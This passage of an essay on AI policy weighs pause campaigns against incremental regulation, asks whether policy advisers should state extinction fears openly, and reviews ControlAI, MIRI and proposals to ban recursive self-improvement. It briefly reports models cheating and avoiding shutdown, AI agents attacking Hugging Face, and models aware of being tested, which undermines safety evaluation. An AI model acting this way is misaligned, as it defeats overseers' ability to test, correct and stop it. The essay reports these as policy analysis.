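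On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, as EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reported. The margin makes the victory look easier than it was. The day before, the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had reportedly agreed on a compromise. Blackburn then abandoned it and became a lead sponsor of the amendment to remove the provision, and almost all the other senators followed her.

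The industry tried again with the annual defence bill and failed. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to withhold money, including rural broadband funds, from states that kept laws he considered burdensome, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* from Senator Mike Moore's office. In 2026, more than 200 lawmakers from 42 states objected to the draft Great American AI Act's proposal to override state laws, as MacKenzie reported in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*.

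Safety advocates were less united over that draft. The ten-year ban had offered them nothing in return, but the draft provided for outside auditors, and they disagreed about whether to accept the trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned the previous autumn that a weak federal standard could stay weak while the technology changed completely, because Congress often needs years to change a law, while California can amend its laws every year.

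### The data-centre bill and the case against a pause

The camps did not agree on the bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction. Leicht treated it as the test case for his argument that a pause is bad politics even for people who think AI might kill everyone.

His first reason is that most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate. Sanders attracted some sympathy from the Republican Josh Hawley, but ideas backed by the left of one party and the right of the other, such as a cap on credit card interest, have rarely become law. Within hours, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman were using words like "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht expects condemning the pause to become an easy way for moderates to show that their own AI bills are friendly to business. A pause campaign would then do harm even when it had no chance of winning.

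He is at least as worried about success. A coalition strong enough to pass a halt would include people who fear for their jobs, their electricity supply or the distribution of wealth, and most of those causes have bigger lobbies than preventing extinction does. He thinks negotiators who had to compromise would give up the parts that matter for catastrophic risk, such as export limits or restrictions on what companies do internally. The pre-emption fight doesn't reassure him, because people only have to agree on what they dislike to block a law.

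Some incrementalists make a related complaint about their own credibility. They argue that if they publicly support a pause but will settle for less, opponents can easily use that against them in every later negotiation over a smaller measure.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply posted on the discussion site LessWrong, disputes nearly every step of Leicht's argument. Its writer thinks Leicht assumes that politics will stay much as it is, although the research firm Blue Rose finds that AI is gaining importance to voters faster than any other issue. The writer expects the president and the security agencies to resist a US-only halt and push for an international one instead. The writer also argues that a law's chance of passing is the wrong measure of success if the law would not prevent the catastrophe.

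The reply also raises a question that incrementalists need to answer. Transparency rules and audits exist partly to discover whether a system is too dangerous. What happens if it is? Leicht would use narrow laws to fix the problems that auditors find, but a legislature could take longer to write one than a company takes to release a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation has a more direct answer, which is that any federal law should give officials legal powers to act when they learn that a catastrophe is imminent. None of the three state laws creates such a power, so officials could not use them to halt a system that an audit found too dangerous.

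Leicht conceded in the comments that he had not fully explained why a pause would give up today's favourable conditions. He now argued that a halt would ruin the investors who pay for the current approach, after which governments or secretive groups might look for methods that need fewer chips and are harder to monitor. He found the prediction about the security agencies too specific, because they would have to be strong enough to delay a popular law for years while diplomats negotiated, but unable or unwilling to kill it.

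Leicht and his critic agree that a popular movement against AI is coming whatever anyone does, but they differ on whether people worried about extinction should join it. Leicht expects these people to have enough influence to damage their own reputation but too little to write the details. His critic finds it hard to imagine them having exactly that much influence.

The available evidence slightly favours the critic. The data-centre bill would ban exports of advanced American chips to any country without laws protecting humanity from existential risks, workers from harm and the environment from damage. That rule might be unworkable, as Leicht thinks, but it does include the safety advocates' concern. Sanders's later bill with Casar goes further and targets superintelligence itself. Neither bill has been through the bargaining that Leicht warns about, so his main prediction remains untested.

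His claim that moderates have no gentler version of a pause to offer has held up less well. In September, Bores and Wiener, who write laws that pass, asked for verified pacing. But they did so after a summer of alarming incidents, so the pause campaign may not have influenced them.

### What the polls can bear

Supporters of both kinds of law say the public is with them. In YouGov's 2023 polls after the open letter, 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause and 19% to 23% opposed one, depending on the wording. Another survey of Americans that year used more neutral wording about a pause on AI research and found 51% in favour, 25% against and 20% neutral. In the same survey, 70% thought the government should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21% did not. Regulation was therefore about 19 points more popular than a pause, though a pause had about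 twice as many supporters as opponents.

These figures predate most people's experience of AI at work, and more recent ones mostly concern milder measures. Kleinman reported in October 2025 that 82% of Republicans thought there should be limits on what AI is allowed to do. The figure is striking for a party whose president wants no guardrails, but almost anyone can agree to unspecified limits, and the Future of Life Institute was quoting it to promote legislation.

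Poll results depend heavily on wording, as the SB 1047 campaign showed. Opponents commissioned a poll that, in Alexander's mocking paraphrase, asked people whether they wanted a horrible bill that would devastate innovation. Supporters then worked with opponents on a question both could accept, and Californians backed the bill by 62% to 25%. Because both sides agreed on the wording, this result is better evidence than a poll either side would have written alone. However, it measured support for audits and safety plans, and people would have to give up much more under a pause.

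A useful poll on a pause would state those downsides. Pollsters could ask whether people would still want a pause if it meant slower medical research, a fall in the value of their pension or a risk that China moved ahead. They could also tell people what many AI scientists fear will happen without one. Support would probably fall from 51% once people heard the downsides and recover somewhat once they heard the scientists' fears, but that is a guess.

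The veto of SB 1047 shows that a favourable poll may do little to get a bill signed. Californians supported the bill by more than two to one, but Newsom evidently did not expect them to punish him for rejecting it. Voters can hold an opinion about AI and still choose a governor based on housing or crime. PauseAI plans to change this by organising voters. Blue Rose found that AI is becoming more important to voters, which suggests that the plan has a chance, although even the fastest-growing issue can matter much less to them than the price of food.

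## Should policy professionals say publicly that they fear extinction?

Most politicians learn about AI from specialists such as think-tank staff, nonprofit lobbyists and researchers who testify at hearings. Many of these specialists think AI could kill everyone, but in a senator's office they often talk about risks that sound more ordinary, such as terrorists using AI to make bioweapons. Since 2023 some pause advocates have called this lying.

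### Lying, softening, silence and choice of topic

Imagine an adviser who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 30%. She also worries about bioweapons, but less. She visits a Senate office to support a bill that would require outside audits of AI companies.

| Behaviour | What the adviser does | What the staffer probably concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The staffer asks what worries her most, and she says bioweapons | Experts fear terrorists more than AI itself |
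| Softening | The staffer asks the same question, and she mentions "tail risks worth monitoring" | The danger is remote |
| Silence | Nobody asks, so she explains the audit bill and leaves | Nothing new about extinction |
| Narrower topic | The office wants a briefing on the dangers of AI, and she spends the hour on bioweapons | Bioweapons are the main danger |

Silence is the easiest choice to defend, because she came to discuss a bill and discussed it. But once the staffer asks what worries her most, staying silent is dodging the question, and naming her smaller worry is a false answer, even though she sincerely has that worry.

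Choosing a narrower topic is harder to judge. A biologist who gives a talk on bioweapons misleads nobody, unless the office wanted to know about the dangers of AI in general, in which case the talk could leave it with the same false belief as a lie. Huppert and Levine define dishonesty as "communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others", which includes dodging questions, according to Chicago Booth. By that definition softening is dishonest, and a narrow briefing may be too.

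At a Senate hearing, Senator Peters asked three witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI. The first two played them down. The third, Jason Matheny, who led the research institute RAND, said "I don't know". On LessWrong, one commenter suggested that this would count as a lie if Matheny privately thought the risk was serious. Arthur Conmy watched the recording and thought Matheny had only been unsure about timing, since the senator had ended by asking when the worst problems might arrive. Another commenter replied that Matheny had avoided the question about apocalypse, which was hiding his view rather than lying about it, and Conmy largely came to agree. None of them could settle the matter without knowing what Matheny believed.

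### "Lying is cowardice"

That argument took place under an essay by Leahy and Alfour (2023), *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour ran Conjecture, the start-up that ControlAI grew out of. They began by writing that in a saner world all progress towards AGI would already have stopped, and that if it does not stop, there is more than a 10% chance that everyone dies.

Leahy and Alfour claimed that many safety specialists privately agree with them but don't say so. In their account, these specialists reason that a stop would be wonderful but isn't feasible, so they should ask for something feasible, and that also asking for a stop would make people take the feasible request less seriously. The specialists conclude that they should be tactical about what they say while avoiding outright lies. But Leahy and Alfour considered it lying to hide a belief in a way that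 predictably misleads people, whatever the motive, and said that specialists who do so to gain influence are lying for personal gain.

Finally, Leahy and Alfour argued that each specialist who spoke tactfully made it harder for everyone else to speak plainly. They said they had often heard that they were a minority and that most of the safety community saw an acceptable way to keep building stronger models, and that AI companies used this against them. They imagined the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the funder Open Philanthropy announcing together that progress should stop. Safety staff at the labs would repeat it, then lab leaders who agreed would say so, and eventually they would all coordinate against anyone who kept racing.

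The definition of lying is too broad. One commenter takes an iron supplement once a week and rarely mentions it, so most people believe something false about him, but nobody would call him a liar. An omission has to matter to the listener to count as a lie. In *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour answered some critics, one of whom had argued that witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" precisely because omissions are not lies. The oath also suggests that a court can't do its work if witnesses leave out what matters, and much the same is true of a legislature.

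The claim about what specialists privately believe is weaker. One commenter put the risk of catastrophe at 35% but thought good responsible scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring it below 5%. Someone with those views can sincerely prefer such policies to an immediate stop. Others feared a pause that halted training but not chip production, and found it hard to say briefly which pause they would support.

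Leahy and Alfour also chose a poor example in Paul Christiano, whose silence they called the loudest of all. He had evidently not hidden his estimate. Around the same time, a truck hired by ControlAI was driving around Parliament Square in London, showing a video of him giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. In a reply that appears to be his, he said he often told people that the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this would be costly and politically hard. A colleague at ARC objected that accusing people of bad faith makes discussion nearly impossible, because nobody can then take the other person's words at face value.

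Eli Tyre, who had talked to a number of people in AI policy while helping to evaluate grants, gave better support for the accusation. He thought many of them said only things they believed but left out beliefs that would sound too strange, and his central example was the bioweapons argument. He suspected that some would understate the risk even if asked directly, though he had no specific evidence of this and said he was not closely involved.

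A person can say publicly that AI could be catastrophic without calling for a pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic commented that he would press a button that stopped AGI progress for 50 years, but he didn't think it was very important for everyone to say so publicly. Another commenter thought people should say clearly that AI could be catastrophic but need not call for a pause. He compared this to climate change, where he thought scientists had helped by saying that the danger was real, but pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm. An incrementalist can therefore accept most of what is right in the essay without becoming a pause advocate.

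### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) that candour works better. He mostly appealed to results, unlike Leahy and Alfour, who mostly appealed to duty.

Soares argues that people take their cue from the speaker, so an adviser who mentions extinction with embarrassment teaches the listener that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. He also argues that advisers have no reason to be embarrassed, since Nobel laureates, heads of AI labs and much-cited researchers have said the problem is real. Finally, he thinks officials are readier to hear about it than advisers suppose. At a dinner in late 2024, he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with a worry that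 superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

Soares also thinks milder messages do damage. They use up meetings, they can make enemies of people who would agree about the larger danger but dislike the small regulation, and listeners may sense that something is off. He argued that asking for annual reports, as SB 1047's supporters did, didn't fit with really thinking everyone might die. He believes politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance saw the bill as an attempt to regulate a normal industry because its backers had not told them about the larger danger.

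Soares used "courage" to mean naming the main problem plainly, which does not require rudeness or certainty. In his example, an adviser tells a senator that he doesn't have to agree with her, offers to explain her reasons, and suggests working together in the meantime where their interests overlap. One commenter who disagreed with Soares on many subjects thought the advice also suited people with milder views, who could say with equal confidence that the threat was real and that society should do more about it.

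### Reasons to hold back

An adviser who sounds extreme may not get a second meeting. One commenter recalled that just before the 2023 open letter, a very senior person in AI governance called it stupid because it would make later policy work much harder. Members of Congress seem to worry about their reputations too. Several praised the book by Soares and Yudkowsky in private, but none would endorse it publicly. If even sympathetic politicians think being publicly associated with the idea would hurt them, an adviser can reasonably fear the same. But this is a stronger reason to be careful in public than to mislead a staffer in a private meeting.

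Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research doubted that a bolder SB 1047 would have done better. He thought a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. Soares replied that he had wanted a different kind of bill, one aimed at extinction. He recalled thinking at the time that this would make it less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted that this could be hindsight. Lower odds of passage matter a great deal to incrementalists whose job is to get the bill passed.

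Some people sound uncertain because they are uncertain. One commenter, reasoning as someone who puts the risk at about 25%, said he could not honestly tell people that AI development was ridiculous and should stop, because a badly designed stop could make things much worse. He gave the example of Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime and got something they had not wanted. Soares thinks advisers argue over whether the risk is 25% or 90% and forget to mention that both sides find the situation reckless. He is right that either figure would alarm most legislators, but an adviser can call the situation reckless and still be unsure what to recommend.

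Shlegeris also warned against treating a contentious belief as obvious, because listeners may not feel free to disagree. He recommended stating the fear plainly while signalling which parts will be harder to accept. In his view, "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that an AI might want to take what people have. A related mistake is to argue that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention because the disaster would be so large. Many people have learned to distrust this kind of argument, and an adviser who privately thinks the chance is 30% should not make it.

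A policy professional's employer may have hired her to promote audits, and her coalition may include groups with no interest in extinction, as the coalition behind SB 1047 did. She should not present her own fear as theirs, but she can still answer a question about her own views. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, wrote about extinction in a personal capacity in September 2026. Legislators may not always distinguish a person's views from her organisation's, so a coalition should agree beforehand on what its members may say if asked.

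Finally, a listener may suspect that the warning is meant to help AI companies. Saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful, and a company might want strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Vance has complained that regulation would entrench the existing technology companies. People who work for AI companies or own shares in them face the most suspicion, and an independent adviser can reduce it by saying who pays her.

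I don't think any of these reasons justifies a false answer to a direct question, and several of them do justify silence.

### How lawmakers respond

The evidence about lawmakers consists mostly of advocates' accounts of their own meetings. The dinner with the elected official is one conversation, and Soares cannot share all the details. He says congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, which persuaded him that the world was ready for a book. Officials who agree to meet the head of MIRI are probably more interested than average, and some may tell him what he wants to hear. The count of supportive politicians comes from ControlAI, which lobbied them.

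Soares reported that he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for comments on their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The seven were not a random sample, and even if they had been, five out of seven would be compatible with a true rate of strong praise anywhere from about 29% to 96%. Praising a book is easier than voting for a law. Soares also reported that few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied, most elected officials declined to comment, and his table of attempts "quickly devolved into chaos".

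Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047 had drawn opposite conclusions from its veto. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial. The endorsements surprised the friend, who still doubted that bluntness would have worked in 2023. Shlegeris thinks opinion in Washington shifted almost entirely because AI became more capable. Soares gives more credit to people who spoke bluntly and to demonstrations of models cheating or avoiding shutdown.

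PauseAI's experience with the public gives some support to speaking bluntly about extinction. A member of its global staff described spending about a year trying to recruit people through other issues, expecting them to become concerned about extinction later. A Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody joined as a result. Media campaigns about copyright did little better. The staff member now wants extinction at the centre of everything the group does. Recruiting activists is different from persuading legislators, but the experience is still some evidence, because the indirect approach could have worked.

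A proper experiment with lawmakers would not be very difficult. Advocates for a bill could prepare two briefings, one that opens with extinction and one that opens with bioweapons, assign them to offices at random, and record which offices asked for a second meeting or supported the bill. If 30% of offices normally asked for a second meeting, the advocates would need about 160 offices in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 45%. Congress has 535 members, and American state legislatures have more than 7,000. Whoever gave the briefings would have to believe both and answer direct questions truthfully.

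### After insiders said it openly

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a thread that Hindustan Times reproduced in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Coxon, who had worked at two of the companies, was making an allegation similar to the one Leahy and Alfour had made in 2023.

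Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger, putting the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but said that the risk from present models was low and that Anthropic was trying its best. Marks wrote that concern tended to rise with seniority inside AI companies, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Both men still worked at Anthropic, so an employee could evidently say such things without resigning first.

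Politicians responded within a day. Cruz called the thread "highly concerning" and AI a "catastrophic risk". Representative Ted Lieu called it "exhibit number 739" for passing the AI Kill Switch Bill, and Lori Trahan said it was past time for Congress to act. Lieu already had a bill to promote, Trahan had released her draft in June, and Bernie Sanders had called for a ban five days before Coxon resigned. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed that the letter had brought three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto the same legislation. But the same article describes a push that the resignation "reignited", so some of the work had begun before the resignation.

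In January 2025, Elon Musk told Senator Cruz that the chance of AI destroying humanity was 10–20%. Soares found Cruz somewhat dismissive in that conversation. By September 2026, Cruz was repeating the figure on television as a reason for alarm. In between, AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and an insider had quit his job. Blunt talk may work much better when events have prepared people for it. If so, the results of 2023 and 2026 are both poor guides to how the next meeting will go.

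Coxon kept his access to politicians after speaking candidly. The speaker of New York City Council, Julie Menin, asked him to testify on 5 October as the council considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). But he was famous by then, and an unknown adviser who said the same thing would be unlikely to get an invitation.

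His warning is also harder to dismiss as a sales pitch because he gave up money to deliver it. He left before acquiring his Anthropic shares. He kept shares in OpenAI, which he called "blood money" at Stanford in November, though he hesitated to give them up. After people mocked him online, he promised the proceeds to AI safety organisations, as he told AFP (2026).

American companies that list their shares must tell investors what could go wrong, so the warnings in Anthropic's share prospectus protect it from lawsuits as well as informing people. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the public version of 26 October devoted over 90 pages to risks and called it unusually candid. In an earlier draft, Anthropic admitted that its models' awareness of being tested significantly limited its ability to judge their safety, according to Hindustan Times'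 *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down the danger. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company.

Both readings are fair. Anthropic named the danger, unlike the adviser who talks about "tail risks", but a reader could finish the document without learning that one of the company's team leads put the chance of extinction above 10%. Investors were not scared off, and Anthropic was worth about $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November.

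The adviser in the Senate office can now mention extinction by citing the prospectus that Anthropic, a trillion-dollar company, filed with the regulator, which makes it hard to call her a crank. Sounding extreme is therefore a weaker reason for silence than it was in 2023. She still worries about sounding like an advertisement, because the best-known warnings now come from companies that are raising money.

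Some of the sequence that Leahy and Alfour imagined has happened. Safety staff at a leading lab have said publicly that AI could kill everyone, and Amodei and Altman have said that the industry should pace its progress, but the companies have not agreed to stop. Coxon, who spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the listing, told AFP that he would prefer to do safety research but thought there was too little time. He now considered AI "a political problem, not a technical problem", and believed that only political action would slow the companies down.

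## Is a professional campaign to ban superintelligence a middle way?

Coxon concluded that AI safety had become a political problem, and ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had reached a similar view before him. These groups want governments to ban superintelligence, a far more radical demand than anything in SB 1047, but they campaign for it with briefings, draft laws, books, advertising and open letters, as a medical charity or trade association might. If this works, it offers a middle way between incrementalists who won't call for a halt and activists who protest in the street for one.

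### One legislator at a time

In December 2024, ControlAI's staff began writing to British politicians they had never met. They ask for a meeting, explain the extinction risk, and invite the politician to sign a public statement. Later they ask signatories to speak in debates or propose legislation. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza reports that by 5 May 2026 about three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings and gathered 125 signatures, 93 from politicians in Westminster and 32 from politicians in the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

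The post's two writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI, so their praise is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. The 48.5% success rate covers only politicians who agreed to meet, and they were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email.

Recruitment has slowed. The campaign passed 100 signatories in December 2025 (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*) and added about 25 in the next five months. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the total at "more than 125". The slowdown may have come because the most sympathetic politicians had already signed, or because the staff turned to drafting legislation. The Westminster signatories are split almost evenly between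 the two houses, so around 46 of the 650 MPs have signed.

ControlAI is trying the same method abroad, usually with one person in each country. By March 2026, its staff had briefed 279 lawmakers in all, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026).

| Country | Briefings | Named supporters | What supporters ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Over 160 meetings by May 2026 | 125 in May 2026 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
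| Canada | 100 lawmakers in about nine months | 13 in June 2026 | A treaty prohibiting superintelligence |
| United States | 18 members of Congress, and staff in over 90 offices | No published count | No joint statement |
| Germany | Under way, with no separate count | 1 in April 2026 | A treaty prohibiting superintelligence |

Signing the British text commits a politician to very little. Signatories note that scientists and AI executives have called extinction a global priority. They agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that the UK should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. The text does not mention a pause, a ban or a treaty, so someone could sign it and later vote against all of them. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success would include "serious and significant investment in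 UK sovereign AI capabilities", which most pause advocates would not call success.

Canadian supporters go further by signing ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. This stronger statement has fewer signatories, though the Canadian campaign is also younger and smaller. They include Liberals, Conservatives and a Bloc Québécois member who signed on behalf of his party's MPs. In April 2026, the German version of the *Campaign Statement* still said that Canada should negotiate the treaty, which suggests that ControlAI expanded the campaign hastily.

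lgonza compared the British campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI's rate is about 94 a year, or 70 counting only Westminster. But Zero Hour asks politicians to support a particular bill, which is a bigger commitment.

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask may be the most instructive comparison. The campaign began in 2005, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs to demand a climate law. The government announced a bill within 18 months, and it became law in 2008. ControlAI could not expect the same speed, because climate change was already a familiar issue, but the Big Ask also had far more public support. ControlAI's British email subscribers have sent over 10,000 messages to politicians, which produced perhaps five to ten signatures.

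### From a signature to a bill

The signatures have led to legislative proposals. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it. An incrementalist could easily support the amendment, because it would restrict nobody until an emergency occurred. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* notes that the amendment might also put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

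In September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI wrote it with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would create criminal offences, restrict the technologies that lead towards superintelligence, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law.

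The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can subvert, displace or get around the human authorities. This definition avoids arguments about whether a machine is cleverer than people, and it would not cover an ordinary chatbot. But a regulator might be unable to tell whether a system could defeat the authorities until somebody had built it, so the ban would have to rely mostly on controls at earlier stages of development.

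The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the pause in the House version of Sanders and Casar's American bill covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold that PauseAI proposed in 2024. Developers could not train or modify such systems during the pause. The ban covers AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November.

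### MIRI's book and its treaty

MIRI took much longer to turn to politics. After two decades of research, its leaders announced in January 2024 that policy and public communication would now come first. They no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time unless governments stopped the race.

In September 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky made their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that training rewards a system for what it does, which gives its makers little control over what it ends up wanting. Evolution gave people a taste for high-calorie food, and people later invented calorie-free sweeteners. In the same way, an AI trained to please its users might come to want something that only resembles pleasing them. An AI far more capable than people could pursue that goal at their expense and would win any fight over it.

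A reader can accept the first half of this argument and still doubt the conclusion, because there was no way to inspect or correct human brains as they evolved, whereas engineers can examine a model and retrain it. The authors reply that such checks will fail once a system is capable enough to get around them.

As a remedy, they suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. MIRI's researchers turned the idea into an example treaty that November. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2024, so inspectors would visit universities and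 medium-sized firms as well as the big laboratories.

Members would also outlaw research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating easier to hide. They could respond to a violation with trade restrictions and sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military force. People could keep using today's models.

Yudkowsky wanted much the same in 2023, when his sentence about airstrikes caused an outcry. Putting the proposal in treaty language lets diplomats and engineers examine each clause, but it does not make the proposal more moderate. A British politician who signs ControlAI's statement has agreed to almost none of it. The professional campaign depends on moving people from that statement towards something like the proposed treaty, and the early signatures don't show how many would make that move.

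### Two statements in the autumn of 2025

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. Its signatories held an unusually wide range of political views, and included Bengio, Hinton, Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Prince Harry, the musician will.i.am and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

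The condition for lifting the ban has two parts, and neither sets a numerical threshold. It does not specify, for example, whether there would be a broad consensus if 80% of AI scientists thought superintelligence would be safe but Geoffrey Hinton did not. The institute left such questions for governments to settle. This helped people who disagreed about almost everything else to sign, as had happened with the 22-word statement of 2023.

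Incrementalists and other critics objected to this vagueness. They argued that nobody can say exactly where advanced AI becomes superintelligence, so nobody could enforce the ban fairly. They also argued that a strict ban might push research underground. Some asked how scientists could reach a consensus about a system that none of them was allowed to build. Scientists could study weaker systems, as Kokotajlo's Plan A proposes. But someone who thinks, as Soares does, that each new level of capability brings new dangers could not fully accept this evidence, and by that standard the ban might never end.

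A month earlier, the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates, and Bengio and Hinton were again among the signatories. The three research and policy nonprofits that organised the call wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for, with an independent body to enforce the agreement. They did not choose the red lines themselves, but suggested examples such as bioweapon design, mass surveillance and AI that copies itself without permission.

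A company that trained a system far smarter than any person and kept it under careful control would violate the October prohibition but might cross no red line. A chatbot far short of superintelligence could cross one by pretending to be human. This makes red lines a better fit for incrementalists, since governments can add them one at a time and developers can keep working.

The call's moderate terms did not make it easier for the US government to accept. Days after the announcement, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "all efforts by international bodies" to govern AI centrally. Trump repeated the point at the UN a year later, so governments are very unlikely to meet the deadline.

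### A ban on recursive self-improvement

In late 2026, many campaigners began to ask for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Bengio had called for a ban on the fully autonomous kind in September, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. Casar said his bill with Sanders would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", in a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In November, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Anthropic to stop pursuing RSI and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

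People in both camps have reason to like the idea. Auditors need time to write reports and diplomats need time to negotiate, and neither would have it in a sudden acceleration. Even people who build AI seldom defend handing that work over to machines. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 and now works at OpenAI, supports laws worldwide to keep people in practical control of AI development. He says so in *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay that otherwise argues against a ban.

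The agreement weakens once someone has to define RSI. Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of it as an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". No such system exists yet. Ban RSI draws its line at "today's level", so no stronger model could work on its successor. The two definitions therefore classify ordinary cases differently.

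| What a company does | Ban on fully autonomous RSI | Ban RSI's line |
|---|---|---|
| Today's model writes code for the next one, and people set the goals | Allowed | Allowed |
| A stronger model does the same work under the same people | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A stronger model studies how to detect deception in AI | Allowed | Apparently forbidden |
| A stronger model plans and builds its successor alone | Forbidden | Forbidden |

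Ball uses the term "weak recursion" for using AI as one input to better AI. He argues that this is a very old pattern, since smiths used iron tools to make more iron and railways carried the material for new track. He says strong recursion, in which a technology plans and produces its own successor, has never happened. He agrees that weak recursion could make AI dangerous faster, and wants companies to accept embedded evaluators, audits and incident reports. But he would not ban weak recursion, because AI companies rely on their models to monitor other models and to help with alignment research.

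His employer would lose a great deal from such a ban, though he writes in a personal capacity. His point about safety research is still serious. Ban RSI could exempt safety work, but that work often improves a model's abilities too, and companies would have every reason to apply the safety label too broadly.

The other side's best reply is that weak recursion may turn into strong recursion without anyone noticing. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Ball suspects that it was mostly people who specified those tasks. But if a model proposes 50 experiments and a tired manager approves them all, a person has formally decided while the model has done most of the thinking. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, told Harvard Gazette that people might even ask each new AI to refine the definition of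 "better", so that later generations could differ greatly from the first. With a fixed line at today's models, nobody would have to identify the moment when people lose control.

Deciding where to draw the line is hard. A later model could be worse than today's at most things but better at AI research, and regulators would need a test that could detect this. They would also have to find out what companies were using their models for. Inspectors can look for the many chips and large amounts of electricity that a large training run needs, but a model that helps with AI research looks like one that helps with any other programming. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* expresses doubt that countries could verify even a treaty on training.

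Evaluators with an employee's access could read what staff ask the models to do, at least in companies that let them in. Few governments would give foreigners that access to a military laboratory. Kokotajlo's suggestion of capping the share of computing power that goes to research might be easier to check, because inspectors could measure it without judging each task. A company could test the stricter approach now by having two teams do similar research, one of them secretly using a forbidden model, and letting evaluators try to identify that team from the records.

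### Do insiders cooperate more readily?

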